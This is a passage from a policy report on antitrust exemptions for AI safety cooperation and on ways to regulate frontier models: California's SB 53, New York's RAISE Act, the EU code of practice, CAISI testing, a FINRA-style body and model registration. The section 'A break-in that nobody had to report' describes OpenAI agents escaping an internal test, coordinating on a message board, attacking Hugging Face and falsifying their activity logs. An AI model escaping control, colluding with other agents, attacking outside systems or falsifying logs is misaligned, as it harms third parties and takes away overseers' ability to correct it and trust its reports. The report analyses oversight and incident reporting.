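| **Exemption for threat information** | Warnings and help with defined risks | Possibly the government, to stop harmful conduct |
| **Wider research law** | Pauses with a defined trigger and time limit | Anyone, but with less to gain |
| **Agency guidance** | The kinds of cooperation it describes | States and private plaintiffs, and the agencies if they change their minds |
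| **Business review letter** | One plan | States and private plaintiffs, and the agencies if they change their minds |
| **Talks convened by government** | Nothing by itself | Anyone, unless a statute such as the Defense Production Act applies |

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a bill in July 2026 that would create a narrow antitrust exemption for AI developers that share threat information, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so attaching a proposal to it can be easier than passing a separate law.

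Felstead describes an earlier draft with a similar purpose, the Law Reform Institute's Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act. The May 2025 draft is modeled on the 2015 law that gives an antitrust exemption to companies exchanging information about cyberattacks. It would let developers exchange "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" to prevent, investigate or mitigate that risk without breaking antitrust law. The institute also proposed letting the Justice Department and the FTC seek an injunction against conduct that would have been illegal without the exemption, though customers could not collect damages for it.

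Suppose developer A warns developer B that A's unreleased model can design a toxin, and sends B the prompts that revealed the problem. The draft would clearly protect A. If A also tells B when it plans to release the model, a court would have to decide whether the date relates to the risk. If A and B then agree to delay their models, they have done more than exchange information. They could argue that the delay is "assistance" in mitigating the risk, but courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly. A bill should settle both questions by protecting release dates only when the recipient needs them to respond to a danger, and by stating whether it covers agreements to delay.

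Felstead proposes amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to cover some safety pauses. The Act currently excludes agreements that restrict how a partner provides its products. The amendment would make an exception for pauses that respond to a specific trigger, such as a newly discovered capability, if the developers agreed on them through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Courts could then no longer hold such a pause illegal per se. Developers that had notified the agencies would also avoid triple damages and might recover their legal fees if they won.

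They could still lose under the rule of reason. Under the Act, courts must consider factors "affecting competition", and the engineers case prevents them from counting safety as a benefit. A pause that saved lives but delayed better products could therefore fail. To protect it, Congress would have to either exempt the pause or tell courts to weigh its safety benefits.

Antitrust agencies can issue guidance without a vote in Congress. Felstead suggests that new guidelines create an express safe harbour for joint safety research, or at least state that the agencies will judge it under the rule of reason. Under the old guidelines, the agencies presumed most collaborations lawful if the companies' combined market share was no more than 20%. A limit like that would be of little use to the leading AI developers, so a new safe harbour would have to depend on the companies' activity instead of their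 size.

The agencies could also issue a shorter policy statement, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. Congress passed its cybersecurity exemption the following year, which suggests that the statement was not enough. Companies had good reason to want more, because a policy statement does not stop private lawsuits. A new administration can also withdraw guidance. One of the Chamber's experts considered this an advantage, since agencies can correct bad guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a bad law.

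A business review letter has similar limits but addresses an actual plan. Felstead suggests that the Justice Department invite developers to apply, which would ease their fear that applying would prompt an investigation. One of the Chamber's experts favoured such letters but regretted having so little confidence in today's agencies. Neither a letter nor new guidelines would have prevented Buist, because subscribers, not the government, brought that case.

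Talks convened by government would have a record, an agenda and officials who could object if the discussion turned to prices. But government involvement would not make an unlawful agreement lawful. The carmakers sued in 1969 had been cooperating on exhaust devices with the government's encouragement. A government may also convene companies for a different purpose, as it did for the White House accord of September 2026. Basu summarised part of the accord's message as "press ahead".

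### Which cooperation needs a new law

Developers need reassurance more than new law to use shared tests, do joint safety research and exchange most incident reports. They can already defend these activities under the rule of reason, and a business review letter from the Justice Department could approve a standing procedure for warnings, so that nobody had to wait for legal advice in an emergency. The best first step would be for A and B to send the department a specific plan for such a procedure, with rules that keep prices and unnecessary release dates out of their messages.

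There is still a reasonable case for a narrow exemption like the one Banks and Schiff proposed. The people deciding whether to send a warning may have only hours, and a letter from the Justice Department would not protect them from customers' lawsuits. An exemption confined to warnings would do little harm to competition, especially if the government could still seek an injunction. It would be hard to describe the exemption as a barrier against competitors if every developer, including C, could receive the warnings.

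A common release standard falls between these cases. If it sets only a minimum, uses objective tests and gives competitors a fair say, guidance may be enough. Companies could still be sued over how they used the standard, but that is a useful check because the standard could exclude their competitors.

An agreed pause or speed limit does need a new law. No letter or policy statement can protect A and B from private plaintiffs, and the engineers case rules out their main justification. An exemption would also let them sign an enforceable contract with a penalty for cheating. Today a court would refuse to enforce that contract if it were an illegal restraint of trade.

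But an exemption would only permit A and B to restrain themselves. C could refuse to sign, release its models early and take their customers, so A and B might never use the exemption. A law requiring every frontier developer to meet the same limit would solve both problems, because it would bind C and because companies don't violate antitrust law by obeying a statute. Congress would also set the terms, instead of the developers.

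Amodei has moved in this direction. In September, the second step he proposed was for frontier companies to "coordinate" on standards and limits. In November, he described that step as governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI, and he outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. The Trump administration's hostility to regulation makes such a law difficult to pass. If Congress would agree only to an exemption, the exemption should let an independent body decide when a pause begins, set an end date in advance, and allow the government to end the pause sooner.

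## What government does in setting and backing standards

Laws that bind every frontier developer vary widely in how much they require government to do. California holds developers to safety promises they write themselves. In June 2026, Dario Amodei proposed letting government keep a dangerous model off the market. Between these two approaches, a government can bring experts and companies together to draft a common code, or supply the tests that everyone uses.

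| Role of government | Example | Who writes the standard | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enforce a developer's promises** | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | The developer | A fine of $1 million per violation in California, or $3 million in New York |
| **Convene a code** | The EU's Code of Practice | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others | Under the AI Act, a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or loss of the European market |
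| **Supply tests** | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government scientists | None |
| **Approve or block models** | Amodei's proposal | Government, or private bodies it authorises | A ban on release |

### Making a developer's own promises binding

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Most of its duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the point at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential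 summaries of its assessments of internal use, and may not punish safety staff who report a violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires an identical framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules.

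If developer A promised a two-month test but ran it for only five weeks, California's attorney general could sue under SB 53. But neither California nor Illinois approves developers' frameworks, so a developer in either state can avoid breaking its promise by promising less. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it. A could rewrite its framework on 1 March to require only five weeks, release the model on 5 March and announce the change on 31 March. Its competitors might notice the change sooner, because A must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release.

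Earlier versions of SB 53 were stricter. According to the California Assembly analysis, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to another analysis from the California Legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

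### A break-in that nobody had to report

The narrower definition of an incident mattered within a year, when OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and that 700 joined the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned of it only because the two companies chose to disclose it.

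SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubted that the break-in met all these conditions. They noted in July that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

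In late August, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. This is evidence of deception, but it came from an investigation that OpenAI had allowed, and it was published after the state official had given his opinion. Arnold and Llerena mainly criticize the law for making reporting depend on facts that only a report or an investigation is likely to reveal. They would give officials the power to investigate and require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, starting with a short notice if an emergency leaves no time for detail. New York's office could write a rule demanding more information after an incident, but the office would still depend on the same narrow definition of an incident.

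Defenders of these laws say evidence has to come before stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to learn about risks while the technology is changing too fast for lasting rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. This is a reasonable case for starting with reporting requirements, but it fails if the most informative incident of the year doesn't lead to a report.

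### Enforced self-regulation

SB 53 resembles part of enforced self-regulation, a scheme that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under this scheme, each company writes safety rules for its own business, and a regulator approves them or sends them back for improvement. The company's own compliance staff do most of the inspecting, and they must tell the regulator if managers overrule them. The regulator audits their work and can punish a breach of the company's rules as a breach of the law.

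Letting companies write their own safety rules is attractive because they know their business best and can update the rules faster than a legislature can. California and New York punish companies that break their rules but don't require government approval of the rules themselves. Requiring approval would stop a developer from writing weak rules, but it would take officials who can tell good rules from bad ones.

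Ayres and Braithwaite also describe a scale of enforcement measures, usually drawn as a pyramid because a regulator should use the mildest ones most often. The regulator begins with persuasion and, only while the company resists, moves up to a warning, a fine, criminal prosecution and finally the loss of a licence. It returns to milder measures when the company cooperates.

A regulator with only one drastic penalty may deter less than one with a range of them. Suppose A would gain $50 million by shortening its test, and the regulator would certainly find out. If the regulator can only close A down, which would cost A $5 billion, it will hesitate to do so over a first offence. If it would act once in 200 cases, A's expected loss is $25 million, so A shortens the test. If the regulator could instead impose a $100 million fine, and would do so 60% of the time, A's expected loss is $60 million,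 so A runs the full test. The power to close A down is still useful, because it gives A a reason to pay the fine and not offend again.

California's only penalty is a fine, and the maximum of $1 million is too low to matter to the largest developers. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes.

### What FINRA adds to an industry body

In the American securities industry, a private body sets and enforces standards under federal supervision. That body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), is a non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms and 600,000 brokers. Almost every firm that sells securities to the public must belong to it. FINRA writes rules for its members, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of them before they take effect. The SEC can also change the rules itself.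 FINRA's inspectors examine members, and its disciplinary panels can fine or suspend them, expel a firm or bar an individual from the industry. Anyone it punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

An AI version of FINRA could turn the two-month test into a rule that developers could not escape by resigning their membership. It would draft the rule, and a federal agency would invite comments and approve it. An expelled developer would lose its right to sell models, a far heavier penalty than the American chemical association could impose. FINRA can also bar the individual responsible from the industry, which deters managers who expect the company to pay any fine.

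Government approval can also protect shared standards from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that stockbrokers could lawfully fix their commissions because Congress had given the SEC power to review the rates. A statute creating an AI body could likewise protect rules that an agency had approved. How well this protection serves the public would depend on the agency's review. The brokers had used fixed commissions to keep prices high, and the SEC abolished them that same year.

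The evidence on FINRA's discipline is mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) covers all registered advisers in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and earlier offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found work in the industry within a year. FINRA could have barred more of them, so the results suggest it used its strongest power too seldom. The results don't show how these advisers would behave without FINRA, because there is no comparable group outside it.

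The history of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, also shows the risk of capture. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided certain price quotes, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to police the dealers, partly because they had too much influence over it. The association had thousands of members. An AI body would have perhaps five, so it would depend even more on each of them.

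The law may also limit a private body's power. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held in a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. A private AI standards body would need an agency willing to review expulsions quickly, or a dangerous developer could stay in business during the review.

### The EU's Code of Practice

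The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce their risks, but gives little detail on how. The European Commission therefore arranged for 13 independent experts to draft a code of practice. More than 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society contributed, and the experts published the final text in July 2025. IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, describes the code as voluntary.

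The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of its AI code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code would hold back innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

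A company that signs the code can show more simply that it is obeying the law. The European Commission promises to focus on whether signatories keep to the code, which makes enforcement more predictable and reduces paperwork. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Meta didn't sign, but it still has the legal duties behind the code. A developer therefore gains little by staying out, which industry associations cannot ensure. xAI, which never joined the Frontier Model Forum, accepted the code's safety chapter.

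The European Commission could not punish anyone for breaking the rules on general-purpose models during the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to fix a problem and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can restrict a model's market access and examine models before release. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

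For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's $1 million. If shortening a test were worth $100 million to the developer, a single California fine would not deter it, even if detection were certain. The European fine would, if the developer thought it had at least a 7% chance of paying the full amount.

Whether the chance of detection is that high depends on the Commission's staff. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and other channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build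 on the models. These channels could raise the chance of detection more cheaply than inspections.

### Supplying tests and technical standards

Developers can keep a common standard only if they can measure the same thing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, develops tests and runs them on developers' models with their agreement. In 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with another weakness could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

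That help is useful and avoids two of the problems with hired verifiers. The developer does not pay CAISI, and a published government test gives A and B a common method without a private agreement between them. However, CAISI works by consent, so it cannot demand access to a model or block a release. Its priorities can also change with the administration. The Commerce Department created it as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025.

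In Europe, two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, do much of this work by writing technical standards at the Commission's request. A company that follows one of these standards is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act. But the bodies missed their 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk uses such as hiring. The EU has since postponed those rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. The code for general-purpose models took less than a year to draft, which suggests that a small group of experts can work faster than a standards committee.

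### Approving and blocking models

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that transparency was the right policy while the risks were uncertain but is no longer enough. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before an airline can fly them. He proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Government could then block or reverse a release if the results showed an unacceptable danger. The tester could be a government agency or one of several private bodies that government authorises.

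Such a system removes the reward for skipping the test, but it can give an advantage to the company whose model is reviewed faster. If officials take 30 days to clear A's model and 60 days to clear B's, A gets a month alone on the market. Companies would then compete for officials' favour, and a government could punish a company it disliked by working slowly. Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism and would limit the power to the four named risks. Fixed deadlines and published reasons for each decision would also help.

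The comparison with aircraft is weakest for the risk of losing control of an AI system, because aviation rules are based on decades of engineering, while AI testers have no settled way to measure that risk.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The Trump administration tried something similar that month with few public rules. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly did not require licensing. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing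 system in practice.

The episode shows that the government can remove a frontier model from the market within days, without a new statute. That speed would be valuable in a real emergency. A developer that has just seen a rival lose its best products for 19 days also has good reason to agree to a government request, so a request alone can be enough.

But developers can learn from a penalty only if they know what it was for. Developer A cannot design a safer model to meet a standard it hasn't seen, and Developer B cannot tell whether officials will treat it the same way. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the terms were still secret in early November. The public therefore can't judge whether the withdrawal reduced a serious danger or was a mistake.

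Export controls also give a company little chance to object. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the usual court review of federal agencies. The FRONTIER Act would give the company a hearing, but it might not come until 40 days after a provisional order. A 19-day withdrawal could therefore begin and end before anyone had to justify it.

### Registering frontier models

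Every kind of enforcement depends on knowing which models exist. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that American governments register cars, pesticides and securities but have no register of AI models. She first proposed one in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. A developer would have to register a frontier model before offering it in the country and disclose its size, the computing power and data used to train it, the tests the developer had run, and what the developer knew about its abilities and risks.

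Registration would not require the model to pass any test. The information would go only to government, so officials could compare all the leading models without revealing one developer's progress to another. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that another had not tested for, officials could ask the second developer to check for it. Running the register would also give government staff the technical experience that most proposals for regulation assume they already have.

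Hadfield would make business customers responsible too. Just as an employer must check that a new hire may legally work, a company buying access to a model would have to check that the model was registered, or pay a penalty. Software could repeat the check each time the customer used the model. Suspending a model's registration would then cut off business customers' access to it, including when a foreign developer was selling to American customers.

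The off-switch would not work on every model. Customers who have downloaded a model's weights can keep running it without contacting the developer, and Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check a model it runs only for itself. A register of models on sale would also have missed one of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had not released it. Requiring registration when training begins would cover unreleased models too. New York's law requires large developers to file their names, addresses and main owners, but these filings do not describe what each model can do.

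### Large developers, small developers and the public

In August 2026, a year after lobbying against SB 53, OpenAI asked California to make it stricter. It wanted the law to require stronger security, as well as monitoring for serious incidents while developers train and test their models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI controls. He warned that the cost could create a "moat" against smaller competitors, but added that the protections might still be necessary.

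OpenAI had already paid for such safeguards, which it said caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that has done so gains if its rivals must pay too, whether it cares about safety, market share or both. As long as the rules apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, they should burden OpenAI's large rivals much more than start-ups. The concern that the rules shield large developers from new competitors would become more serious if California lowered the threshold.

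There is better evidence that industry influence has weakened the rules. The public record shows that legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty by 90% and removed the audits. In Europe, the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen told companies that the EU's code was "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. She may only have been trying to win signatures, and independent experts drafted the code, but a regulator should also be able to say that its code is aligned with the public's needs.

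To counter capture, Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with companies and the right to sue if the regulator fails to act. By contrast, SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and lets only the attorney general sue for a penalty. Some secrecy is sensible, since someone might learn from a report how to carry out an attack, but a few outside experts sworn to confidentiality could still check whether officials were doing their job.

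SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical incidents, but to protect small companies, it fines only the large ones. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that hid a critical incident would break the law but owe no civil penalty under the Act. A modest fine for failing to report would add little burden for start-ups, because filing a report takes little time or money and an honest company would never pay the fine.

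### Where national rules stop

A state or country can set conditions for selling a model to its residents, wherever the developer is based. It has far less power over a model that a foreign company trains and uses at home. The Hugging Face break-in showed that such a model can do damage elsewhere before it goes on sale. If strict rules slow A in California while B faces none abroad, A is again in the position of the only developer that runs the test.

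On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, did not sign and so made no promise to enforce anything. Google and Meta did not sign either.

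Sharing alerts is the most practical of these promises because governments can warn each other without first agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act already lets the EU share confidential information with countries outside it under suitable agreements. If the United States signed one, the EU could tell American officials about a dangerous incident even when no American law required the developer to report it.
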